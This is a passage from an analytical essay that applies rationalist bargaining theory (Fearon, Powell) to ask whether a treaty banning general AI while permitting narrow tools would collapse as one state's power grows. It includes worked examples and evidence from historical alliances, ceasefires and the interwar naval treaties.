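# How shifting power could cause an AI treaty to collapse

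## What a commitment problem is and why an AI treaty could have one

A commitment problem arises when two sides both prefer a deal to a conflict, but one of them would later gain by breaking the deal and cannot bind itself to keep it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off. The same problem could affect a tool-only treaty, which several writers have proposed and which would ban general or superintelligent AI systems but permit narrow AI tools. Superintelligent here means substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. A narrow AI tool does one kind of task, such as finding software flaws or designing materials, and does not pursue goals of its own.

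Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that bans training general AI systems but lets them improve specialised AI tools. Neither trains a general system, and inspectors find no violations. One state, the leader, had better tools when it signed, and it keeps improving them. Its flaw-finding software fixes holes in its own power grid and military networks and finds new ones in its rival's. Its materials tools speed up the development of batteries, engines and armour. After a year the difference is hard to notice. After six or seven, the other state, the lagging state, could no longer expect to hold its own in a war, or in a race to general AI if the treaty ended. Although both states have complied with the treaty, there has been a power shift, a change in what each could secure by force or by leaving the treaty. The lagging state could foresee this from the start, when it was still strong enough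 to act.

No tool-only treaty is in force, so there is no direct evidence of whether states would act on that foresight. Every claim about how such a treaty would hold up is a prediction based on theory and precedents in other fields.

### Why war is a puzzle

Wars destroy lives and wealth, and governments know this before they start them. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard account of why they fight anyway on this fact. If two states could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome today and save the lives and money that the war would have consumed. So, as Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist explanations for war*, saying that a state went to war because it expected to gain explains little. An explanation must also show what kept the two sides from finding a deal that avoided those losses.

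In his example, two states must divide a prize of $100. Either can refuse to bargain and fight instead. A war costs each side $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). That $30 is each state's outside option, which is what it can secure without the other's consent, and neither should accept less. Every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 gives both states more than war would, and these splits make up the bargaining range. The range exists because fighting would destroy $40 in total. That $40 is the bargaining surplus, which the states can divide if they stay at peace.

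More generally, let *p* be the chance that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. As long as war costs something, there are shares between those two numbers that both states will accept. Fearon's argument assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither government enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that both recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently.

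If A becomes stronger, *p* goes up and the range shifts in A's favour, but it does not close. In this model, an unequal balance of power therefore leads to an unequal peace and gives no reason for war. The same holds for a treaty between a strong AI power and a weaker one, where the alternatives to a deal include leaving the treaty and racing, as well as fighting.

Fearon finds two main ways in which rational governments can still miss a deal. One is private information. Each state knows things about its own forces and its own resolve that the other does not. If both feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them. Talking ought to cure this, except that each side does better in the bargaining if it looks stronger than it is, and a general who proves that a war plan would work may ruin the plan by revealing it. The other way is the commitment problem.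 (Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thinks them a weak explanation, since states can usually add money or concessions on some other issue.)

A tool-only treaty could face both private information problems and commitment problems. A state that hides its best flaw-finding tool creates a private information problem, which inspectors could help with. But a commitment problem can persist even when inspections are perfect and the two governments agree on all the facts.

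### Why a rising state's promise fails

Suppose the two states in the example expect to divide a new $100 every year. This year they are evenly matched and agree on $50 each. Next year the leader's chance of winning a war will be 80 percent. Fighting will then be worth $60 to the leader, more than its share under the old deal, and nothing to the lagging state. The new bargaining range gives the leader between $60 and $100. A peaceful deal is available in both years, but the states have no way to make this year's terms last into the next.

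The leader can promise to keep taking $50, but no court can enforce that promise between states as one could within a country. Both governments can work out that next year the leader will be able to demand more and get it. The leader can offer a larger share now to make up for the lagging state's later losses, but it has only this year's prize to give away, and the losses recur every year. If the expected drop in the lagging state's power is large enough relative to the cost of war, it is rational for that state to fight now, even though both sides would have preferred a binding deal.

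A commitment problem can arise without a greedy or deceitful leader. In more traditional accounts, states distrust each other because they cannot read each other's intentions, or because intentions may change. Fearon rules out both causes by assuming that two states understand each other's motives perfectly and that neither secretly wants conquest. The promise still fails, because the state that makes it will later have both the incentive and the ability to ask for more. The lagging state fears the peace it will have to accept, in which it gives way in a border dispute or agrees to trade terms it could once have refused. It can fear this even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

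Fearon gives the example of 1914, when Russia's growing military power alarmed German leaders. Russia's leaders might well have wanted to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But a stronger Russia would have drifted into a more assertive policy whatever its wider ambitions, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. Claims about an AI treaty should probably be just as modest.

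Fearon also describes a variant that fits tool-only treaties rather closely, in which the thing a state concedes is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands as leverage for further demands, and the Winter War followed. Permission to keep improving narrow tools is a somewhat similar concession. The lagging state grants it at signing, and it strengthens the leading state in every later negotiation.

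In Fearon's analysis, however, a concession of this sort leads to war only if the states cannot divide it finely enough, so that even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the military odds. Land with a single commanding hill is an example. AI tools may be easier to divide, which would help the treaty, since negotiators could permit a model that reads X-rays and restrict one that breaks into networks. A rising state may also want to accept such limits. Fearon notes that it can gain by giving away or capping part of its new strength, because it then avoids being attacked.

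### Prevention, preemption and other ways to break a treaty

An attack that results from a commitment problem like this one is preventive, meaning that the attacker wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the rival is about to strike and tries to strike first. Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers with no sheriff in town. Each would rather leave the other in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. The threat of later retaliation, which usually discourages broken promises, fails here because the victim would be dead.

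Fearon regards preventive motives as more common and more important in practice than preemptive ones. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they began to worry about it only late in the crisis, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A tool-only treaty also raises mainly the preventive danger. The lagging state has a window of opportunity, a limited time in which it can still act with bearable losses, and this window slowly closes as the other side's tools improve. But some tools could add a preemptive danger. A secret flaw in an enemy's network is useful only until the enemy repairs it, so whoever knows about the flaw has a reason to act early once a crisis has begun.

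A treaty could collapse into war, but it could also collapse less violently. The lagging state might withdraw openly and start training general systems, stay in and cheat, or sabotage the leader's data centres and deny it. The leader might also withdraw, once its tools have made it strong enough to take anything the treaty gives it. The lagging state has most reason to fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A government that expected its rival to gain such a lead would have little to lose by breaking the treaty first.

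### The treaties on offer

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. *How to not build AGI*, a part of the essay, sets out the terms. The United States and China would lead an agreement against superintelligence, and governments would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They would also cap the speed of computation. Below the caps, developers would face the strictest legal liability for systems that are highly capable, autonomous and general all at once. Developers who could show that their system is weak, narrow or passive would get lighter treatment.

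That leaves many kinds of AI. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* lists what Aguirre calls Tool AI: narrow systems that beat any human at their one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, "oracles" that answer questions but do not act, scientific models, and even general systems at a human but not superhuman level. This category includes more than narrow tools, so the power shift could be larger. Aguirre also urges the US government to pursue such systems through a national "Apollo project" that would include AI-driven science and rewriting existing software to be provably secure. He presents this as a gain for national security, and it might be one for the United States, but a lagging state would see it as a plan for the leader to grow faster. Aguirre does worry about concentrated power, but his remedies, such as putting AI companies under public ownership and giving AI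 assistants a legal duty to their users, would spread power within a society and do little to reassure a rival government.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some developers were already using in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research, but it aims to leave room for "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". A technical body could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director judges safe, and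 some of these exceptions could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Washington and Beijing would each hold a veto over the exceptions, which matters for the commitment problem because whichever country was behind could block a large tool it saw as a threat. But neither could veto the other's small training runs or stop it from using permitted tools more skillfully.

Under such a draft, the gap in general-purpose models would probably narrow, though the gap in narrow tools could still grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They also argue that both states might tolerate a good deal of inequality, because if racing to superintelligence carries even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, leaving the treaty is a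 terrible option for everyone. That argument would keep governments in a treaty only to the extent that they believe the risk is that high, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The agreements governments have signed so far are much looser. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The intergovernmental body is headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which followed in November, is a diplomatic statement of shared responsibility for safe AI. No agreement in force bans general AI.

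### When the stronger state is the one that rises

Most writing about shifts in power describes a challenger that grows until it threatens to overtake the dominant state, which then considers going to war while it can still win. Under a tool-only treaty, the dominant state is the one that grows stronger, and the state with a motive to act early is already the weaker one.

Fearon's logic still applies when the state gaining power is already ahead, because it depends on how far the odds of winning will shift and how damaging a war would be, not on who starts out stronger. But a weak state that attacks will probably lose, so quieter breaches of the treaty are more attractive to it than open war. Its odds also have less room to get worse, since a state that would lose four wars out of five has less left to protect than one that would lose half. Both factors make a preventive war less likely than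 in the usual case of a rising challenger. However, a rising challenger has good reason to be careful, since a stronger power may crush it before it has finished growing. A leader that is already stronger has much less to fear from its rival, so it has less reason to hold back.

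## How to test whether a treaty can survive a shift in power

States often live through shifts in power without going to war, so a treaty can survive some change in the balance of power between its members. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows that a deal must fail when the power that shifts to one side in a single period exceeds the bargaining surplus.

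Powell's test applies to more than war. He found the same structure in studies of coups, long civil wars, and politicians who add bureaucracy to a policy so that their successors cannot change it. In each case, two sides want to divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the stream, and the amount each can lock in changes over time. A tool-only treaty fits this description if the benefits are what the two states gain under it, such as trade, safety and influence.

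### What each side can take

Suppose that the two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period, forever. A period is the time between one bargain and the next. States care less about benefits that come later, so the model multiplies each period's benefits by a discount factor, δ (delta), for every period they have to wait. If δ is 0.99, a benefit in the next period is worth 99 percent of the same benefit now. The whole stream is then worth

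*B* = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

which comes to 100 if δ is 0.99 and to 10 if δ is 0.9.

Either state can refuse to bargain and fight instead. The winner takes the whole stream, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. If the leader wins with probability *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*)*B* from fighting, and the lagging state can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*B*. These are the amounts the two can lock in. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the same mathematics describes a war that ends in a split, with *p* as one side's share.

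In the example used from here on, the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and a war destroys a tenth of the benefits. With δ at 0.99, the benefits total 100, so the leader can lock in 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 and the lagging state can lock in 36. Those add up to 90, which leaves a bargaining surplus of 10.

### The most the leader can promise

The lagging state will accept no less than 36 to keep the peace. The leader can give it this period's benefits, which are worth at most 1, and promise it a share of later benefits. But nobody will believe a promise that leaves the leader with less than it can lock in next period.

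Write *L*₀ for what the leader can lock in now, *L*₁ for what it can lock in next period, and *W*₀ for what the lagging, weaker state can lock in now. From next period onward, the leader can credibly promise no more than *B* − *L*₁. The lagging state has to wait one period for that, so its largest credible offer is worth

1 + δ(*B* − *L*₁)

and bargaining fails if *W*₀ is larger. This period's benefits and all the later ones together make up the whole stream, so 1 + δ*B* is simply *B*. The condition for failure becomes *W*₀ > *B* − δ*L*₁. Moving the terms around and subtracting *L*₀ from both sides gives Powell's inequality:

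δ*L*₁ − *L*₀ > *B* − (*L*₀ + *W*₀)

A treaty fails this test if the amount the leader can take for itself grows, over one period, by more than the bargaining surplus. The leader then cannot concede enough to keep the peace.

Fearon's model of preventive war is the simplest case. The leader's chance of winning rises once, from *p* to *p* + *D*, and stays there. Putting those chances into Powell's inequality and multiplying through by 1 − δ, so that everything is a share of the total, gives

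(1 − *d*) × [δ(*p* + *D*) − *p*] > *d*

For very patient states, with δ close to 1, this condition simplifies to *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If a war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, the deal fails when the leader's chance of winning is about to jump by more than about 11 percentage points.

Now suppose that the leader's tools will raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75. With δ at 0.99, the leader can lock in 67.5 next period. The most it can credibly offer the lagging state today is 1 + 0.99 × (100 − 67.5), or about 33.2. The lagging state can get 36 by fighting, so it fights. In the inequality, the shift of 0.128 exceeds the surplus of 0.1.

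With δ at 0.9, the treaty survives the same jump. The whole stream is worth only 10, and the lagging state can get 3.6 by fighting. The leader can credibly offer more than that: 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.75), or about 3.9. The shift is now 0.068, less than the surplus of 0.1.

### Patience and the length of a period

The more patient states are the ones that fight here, even though patience usually helps people cooperate. The lagging state's losses lie in the future, and a patient government gives them more weight. Patience also makes the leader's only reliable offer, this period's benefits, look smaller relative to the whole stream of benefits. That offer is a tenth of the stream's value when δ is 0.9 and a hundredth when δ is 0.99.

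The two discount factors could describe the same government. One that discounts the future by 1 percent a month discounts it by about 11 percent a year, since 0.99 to the twelfth power is 0.886. For such a government, a jump of 0.15 would break the treaty if it happened from one month to the next but not from one year to the next, because the slower shift gives the leader a year's benefits to offer instead of a month's.

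So an estimate of *D* is useless without a timeframe. Someone who says that AI tools will add 10 points to the leader's chance of winning has to say by when, and how soon the two states could renegotiate. A period might be five years if the treaty fixed its terms for five years at a time, or a few months if the two governments could revise the terms whenever they liked.

### Who keeps the surplus

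Powell's test is generous because it assumes the lagging state gets everything the leader could credibly give it. In his version of Fearon's model, the lagging state makes the offers and therefore keeps the whole surplus. If the leader makes take-it-or-leave-it demands instead, the lagging state gets no more than it could by fighting.

That changes the result a great deal. With a jump of only 0.05 and δ at 0.99, the lagging state could get 31.5 by fighting next period, so a leader that set the terms would leave it with that amount. Even if the leader first handed over all of this period's benefits, waiting would be worth only about 32.2 to the lagging state, compared with 36 for fighting now. The lagging state would therefore fight, even though the shift easily passes Powell's test.

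Fearon's original model is closer to this harsher version, since the rising state makes the demands. He also treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which hardly matters to a patient state compared with an endless stream of benefits. So if the states are patient, almost any lasting rise in power is enough to cause war in his model. Powell treats the damage as the loss of a fraction of all future benefits, which seems closer to a war that wrecks cities and trade for a generation. He also observes that the more bargaining power a state has, the better protected it is against a shift in power.

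If a treaty fails Powell's test, there is no version of it that both states would keep. Passing is a weaker result because it shows only that at least one such version exists. The leading state must also be willing to settle for that version, and a state that is ahead and still growing will probably want to set the terms.

The condition also covers the two other commitment problems that Fearon describes. Suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, and being attacked first lowers it by *f*. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, which shifts power by 2*f*. Patient states cannot keep the peace if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. In the example, a first strike worth more than 11 points would be enough to break the peace, whether the advantage came from missiles or from a secret flaw in the other side's networks.

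In the remaining case, the concession itself makes the other side stronger. In Fearon's model, even a small sudden jump in power can then lead to war. Powell finds that if fighting destroys a fixed share of the benefits and the state losing power holds the bargaining power, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) can lead to war. In the example, that is again 11 points. He thinks jumps of that size are less plausible when the states are bargaining over land.

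### Steady growth

Tools may also improve in many small steps. In the example, with δ at 0.99, one step of 0.05 gives a shift of 0.039, well below the surplus of 0.1. A government that applied Powell's test one period at a time might find that the treaty passes every time, even if the steps add up to a large shift in power.

In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) studied a model in which a shift in power can run over any number of periods. He found that war follows under a broader set of conditions than earlier work had shown. Relatively slow shifts can cause a war if they persist, and the war may come only after a delay. This finding brought bargaining models closer to power transition theory, an older school that explains great wars by decades of unequal growth.

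The reasoning behind Powell's inequality extends to several periods without much trouble. Suppose that the lagging state looks *n* periods ahead. At the very best, the leader gives it all the benefits until then. From that point on, the leader will insist on whatever it can lock in by fighting. The shift to compare with the surplus is then

(1 − *d*) × [δⁿ × *p*ₙ − *p*]

where *p*ₙ is the leader's chance of winning after *n* periods. Five steps of 0.05 take the leader from 0.6 to 0.85, and the shift comes to 0.9 × (0.951 × 0.85 − 0.6), or 0.188. The treaty fails.

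| Rise in the leader's chance | Discount factor | Shift (surplus is 0.1) | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.128 | No |
| One jump of 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.068 | Yes |
| One step of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.039 | Yes |
| Two steps of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.077 | Yes |
| Three steps of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.115 | No |
| Five steps of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.188 | No |
| Five steps of 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.088 | Yes |

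Foreseeing three of the five steps is enough to give the lagging state a reason to fight. If something prevented it from acting at the start, it would still have reason to fight after two steps, with the leader at 0.70 and three steps to go. After the third step, the remaining shift would be only 0.075, and the lagging state would do better to accept the leader's terms than to fight, provided that the leader left it enough of the surplus.

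The last row of the table has a negative number because less patient states discount the leader's future strength faster than it grows. The same happens with patient states when growth is very slow. With δ at 0.99 and the leader starting from 0.6, steady growth of less than about 0.6 points a period never breaks the treaty by this test, however long the growth continues.

Looking several periods ahead also makes the choice of period length matter much less. The formula uses only the total rise and the total discounting over the whole span, so dividing a year into months or weeks gives the same result. With the one-period test, an analyst can make almost any shift look harmless by choosing short enough periods.

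In the five-step example, the lagging state attacks at once, because each step takes 4.5 off what it could get by fighting and the leader can give it at most 1 per period to wait. Suppose instead that the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.6 for ten periods before it starts to climb. Both states can see that a war is coming, but both prefer to wait, because each period of delay lets them share the full benefits, which war would have cut by a tenth. The lagging state will hold off as long as the leader's chance is rising by less than about 0.7 points a period, and will attack just before the steep part of the climb. A tool-only treaty could therefore run for years without a violation, while the tools were still fairly weak, and its members could have been planning for its end the whole time.

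### When the lagging state has little left to lose

The leader's chance of winning cannot rise above 1, so *D* can never be larger than the chance that the lagging state has left. In the example, that is 0.4. For very patient states, the largest possible shift breaks the deal only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > *d*

When war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the lagging state will fight only if its chance of winning today is more than 11 percent, or about 12 percent with δ at 0.99. This holds even if the leader is about to become unbeatable.

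If a lagging state has a one in ten chance of winning a war now, fighting is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 100, or 9. If it waits, the leader will be certain to win any later war but would still prefer to avoid one, because the leader would lose a tenth of everything. The leader could therefore credibly let the lagging state keep up to a tenth of the later benefits. That share plus this period's benefits is worth about 10.9, more than the 9 from fighting now.

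This result is reassuring for a treaty whose leader is very far ahead when the parties sign. But everything the lagging state can get comes from the losses the leader avoids by not going to war, and the leader might not share that saving. A decisive strategic advantage could also eliminate the saving. If the leader's tools let it disable the other side's forces with almost no losses, it could lock in nearly the whole stream next period. The leader's largest credible offer would then fall from 10.9 to a little over 1, and the weak state would do better to take its one in ten chance.

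### Leaving and racing instead of fighting

The alternative to a deal considered so far is war, which between the most likely leader and lagging state would be a war between nuclear powers. That would surely destroy more than a tenth of what they have to divide. Once the destroyed share, *d*, reaches a half, *d*/(1 − *d*) reaches 1, and by Powell's test no rise in the leader's chance of winning could break the deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But it adds that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if its rival were close to a decisive strategic advantage.

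A lagging state can also leave the treaty and race to build general AI. The model covers this case too, because it needs only an outside option that settles matters with some loss. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, have already applied the Fearon and Powell model to trade wars, in which the declining state fights with embargoes, sanctions or very high tariffs. They argue that a rising state may deliberately keep some trade barriers in place, because a smaller market is less worth fighting over.

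In an AI race, *p* is the leader's chance of winning the race, and *D* is how much the permitted tools add to that chance. They may add a quite different amount to its chance of winning a war. For example, software that designs chips or writes code would help in a race, but better air defence would not. The same treaty could therefore pass the test for a race and fail the test for a war, or the reverse.

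The destroyed share, *d*, now includes the cost of racing, the loss of whatever the treaty provided, and the danger that the winner builds a system it cannot control. Governments are likely to disagree most about this number. If racing carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, the figure that Scher and colleagues use for illustration, *d* is at least 0.1 and the results of the example apply. If *d* is above about 0.29, no shift could break the treaty in the example, because even the largest possible shift, 0.4, would be too small. But if a patient government puts *d* at 0.02, a jump of little more than 2 points is enough to make it leave.

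*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a strong case for a high *d*. It argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, and that no rational state would want to develop superintelligence if it could trust, even to a limited extent, that others were not doing so. States that believed this would see little value in leaving to race, so the treaty could survive large shifts in power. But the lagging state acts on its own estimate of the danger. A government that had always thought the warnings exaggerated would have joined for other reasons and would feel free to leave.

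Winning a race may also not give a lasting advantage. The model requires the winner to keep its prize, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that rivals might expect an American decisive strategic advantage to be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or gain an advantage elsewhere. In that case, winning the race is worth less to both sides, the bargaining surplus is larger, and a shift in power does less damage.

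Leaving also takes time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement that caps training runs. Finke bases this on how long it takes to build a large data centre. The fastest so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build will take about a year. A lagging state that gave notice openly would be warning the leader, which could also use those months to prepare for the race. The lagging state should therefore estimate its chances as of the day the race begins in earnest, when they will be worse than on the day it decides to leave. For the same reason, a period shorter than a few months makes little sense in this version of the test.

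Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that the great powers would have little material reason to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. If so, penalties for leaving would add little to *d*.

### What the model leaves out

Powell's inequality covers only two states. An AI treaty would have more, and some states might stay outside. Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO. In the exit he treats as typical, a state outside the agreement that was previously far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build the facilities. The leader and the lagging state within the agreement might then both want to leave, even though neither has gained on the other. A third state could also help hold the treaty together, because two rivals that weaken each other in a war or a race leave an onlooker better off.

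The model also treats each state as a single person, which leaves out a way peace can fail without any shift in power between the states. Powell describes a case where two factions compete to govern a country. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose this country is the lagging state in the example and bargains only once. The faction in power keeps 80 percent of whatever the country gets, and the other faction gets 20 percent. The governing faction has a 40 percent chance of staying in office if it accepts a deal and an 80 percent chance if it fights and wins. If the country loses, both factions get nothing.

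As a single actor, the country would settle for 36 percent of the benefits, but its government will not accept less than about 56 percent because it will probably lose office if it makes a deal. The leading country would rather fight than give up more than 46 percent. The two countries, as single actors, could therefore agree on any share between 36 and 46 percent, but no share is acceptable to both the leading country and the other country's government. The opposition could close the gap if it could credibly promise to share more generously after taking office, but nobody can enforce that promise either.

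Changes of government, which the model ignores, also make the leader's promises harder to trust. Patell and Guest note that a country's aims can swing widely as new people take office or as the same people change their minds, so a rival may doubt that today's restraint will last. They add that rivals may assume the worst about how officials would behave with more power than anyone has held before.

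The inequality leaves out what states spend on forces to deter an attack. Powell treats this spending as a separate cause of war. If two patient states together spend more on guarding against each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them will prefer to fight, even if their relative power never changes. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A treaty that left each side free to improve its hacking tools could create a milder burden of this kind, since both would have to keep finding and repairing flaws in all their own systems.

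Finally, both states in the model know the odds and agree on them, but real governments will be guessing. They may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. Patell and Guest think such doubts make reassurance easier. In the example, with δ at 0.99, the lagging state can tolerate a one in four chance that the leader's tools will soon make it unbeatable, since the expected shift is 0.084. At one in three, the expected shift is 0.113 and the deal fails, yet no government could confidently tell those two probabilities apart.

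Errors can preserve a treaty as well as destroy it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that policymakers will dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But a treaty that survives because the lagging state underestimates the leader's tools could collapse if that state finds out how capable they are. Powell describes a similar change in the 1930s, when Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, then became more willing to fight as it grew surer that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Inspectors who gave the lagging state an accurate picture of the leader's progress might also make that state more willing to fight.

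## What happened to past agreements when power shifted

Political scientists have counted how often agreements broke after a member's power changed, and the history of two arms treaties shows how such a change can combine with other causes. Nobody can run Powell's test on a real treaty, because the bargaining surplus is too hard to measure.

### Alliances

The clearest numbers concern military alliances. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, studied alliance commitments from 1816 to 1944 and found that states kept their promises about 75 percent of the time when war came. A change in a state's power since the alliance was formed strongly predicted that it would break its promise. States were also more likely to break their promises if their policymaking process had changed, if they were not democracies, or if they were major powers.

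An alliance can also end before any war tests it. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, followed 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A member violated or renounced 105 of them, and the members renegotiated another 75. Only 47 ran to their planned end. Most of the others either were still in force when the study period ended or ended because a member lost its independence.

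Leeds and Savun measured power as a state's share of the capabilities of all states, using a standard index with six components. They recorded a shift once either member's share had moved more than 10 percent from its level at signing. After a shift, the hazard of an early end was 88 percent higher. (The hazard is the risk that an alliance still in force will end at a given time.) They also estimated violation and renegotiation separately, and their coefficients for violation translate into these changes in risk:

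| Condition | Change in the hazard of violation |
|---|---|
| A member's power has changed by more than 10 percent | +154% |
| A member's political institutions have changed | +76% |
| A member has just formed a new outside alliance | +119% |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | −59% |
| The agreement also covers non-military cooperation | −62% |
| The agreement is a treaty that required ratification | No clear effect |
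| The agreement has a specified duration | No clear effect |

The allies studied revised their terms fairly often, but a change in power had no clear effect on whether they did. It mainly made them more likely to break the agreement. This fits poorly with the optimistic reading of bargaining theory, in which states usually respond to a new balance of power by revising their terms.

The lower risk in unequal alliances applies to those between major and minor powers. The United States and China would both count as major, so the finding does not favour a tool-only treaty, even though one member would be ahead. The result for non-military cooperation is more useful, because negotiators could tie an AI treaty to trade or other benefits. However, Leeds and Savun concede that they cannot separate the effect of such provisions from the circumstances that led states to include them. For example, friendlier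 states may write broader agreements.

Their measure of power also fits the question here only loosely. It compares each state with the whole world and counts gains as well as losses. If two allies both increased their share of world power by a fifth, that would count as a shift, even though neither had gained on the other. The finding held whether Leeds and Savun set the threshold for a shift at 5 percent or 30. That makes it more robust, but it doesn't show how large a shift an agreement can withstand, which is what Powell's test is about.

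A more basic difference between arms treaties and alliances is that the members of an arms treaty are threats to each other. A change in power can end an alliance even if neither member fears the other, because an ally that grows weak is less useful and one that grows strong may no longer need help. Leeds and Savun left out pacts in which states promise only not to attack each other, because they thought the durability of such pacts depended on whatever makes peace last. An arms treaty between rivals is probably closer to one of those pacts than to an alliance.

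The alliance figures may also be a poor guide to shifts that everyone can see coming. Leeds and Savun assume that leaders sign with reasonable expectations, so that an alliance becomes vulnerable when conditions change. States considering a tool-only treaty could predict much of the shift before signing. They might write terms that allow for it or refuse to sign, and no dataset of agreements includes the ones that states refused to sign.

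### Settlements after wars

Ceasefires and peace settlements are a better comparison because they bind enemies. The political scientist Suzanne Werner argued in Emory Report's *Werner studies the aims of war and the cost of peace* (1998) that a settlement should last as long as the bargaining positions behind it stay the same. If one side grows faster than the other, it may fight for better terms. Her example was Germany, which by the late 1930s was strong enough to overturn the Treaty of Versailles.

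Werner's article *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) compared three explanations for why wars resume: the settlement left the original dispute unresolved, nobody enforced the settlement, or the parties had an incentive to renegotiate it. It found the most support for the incentive to renegotiate, and changes in relative power after the war made renewed fighting more likely.

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) put more weight on the agreement itself. Fortna estimated how long peace lasted after wars, allowing for how decisive the victory was, how much the war had cost and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements went with longer peace. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all mattered.

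Fortna found in *Peace Time* (2004) that states usually put more effort into building peace in the most difficult cases. This suggests that states don't sign strong agreements only where peace would have lasted anyway, and that a simple comparison would tend to make strong agreements look less effective than they are.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, replied that such measures are often not enough once a government believes another war would get it better terms. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if third parties had pressured the two sides into them. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles, presumably because both sides could see what terms the balance of power would support.

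Fortna's and Werner's results are compatible. An agreement can make cheating harder and still fail because its terms no longer match the balance of power. Strong agreements help on average, but this does not show that they would help enough when one member is growing quickly.

Unlike two armies that have just fought, two governments with secret software do not know even roughly how their strength compares, so an AI treaty would lack one advantage that some ceasefires have. Leaving an arms treaty also does a government much less damage than restarting a war, so by Powell's test a smaller shift in power should be enough to break the treaty. Arms treaties might therefore fail more often than ceasefires, though often less violently.

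### The naval treaties between the world wars

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford, and Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its navy. In February 1922, at a conference in Washington, these three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This was a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies, and the treaty applied the same ratio to their aircraft carriers.

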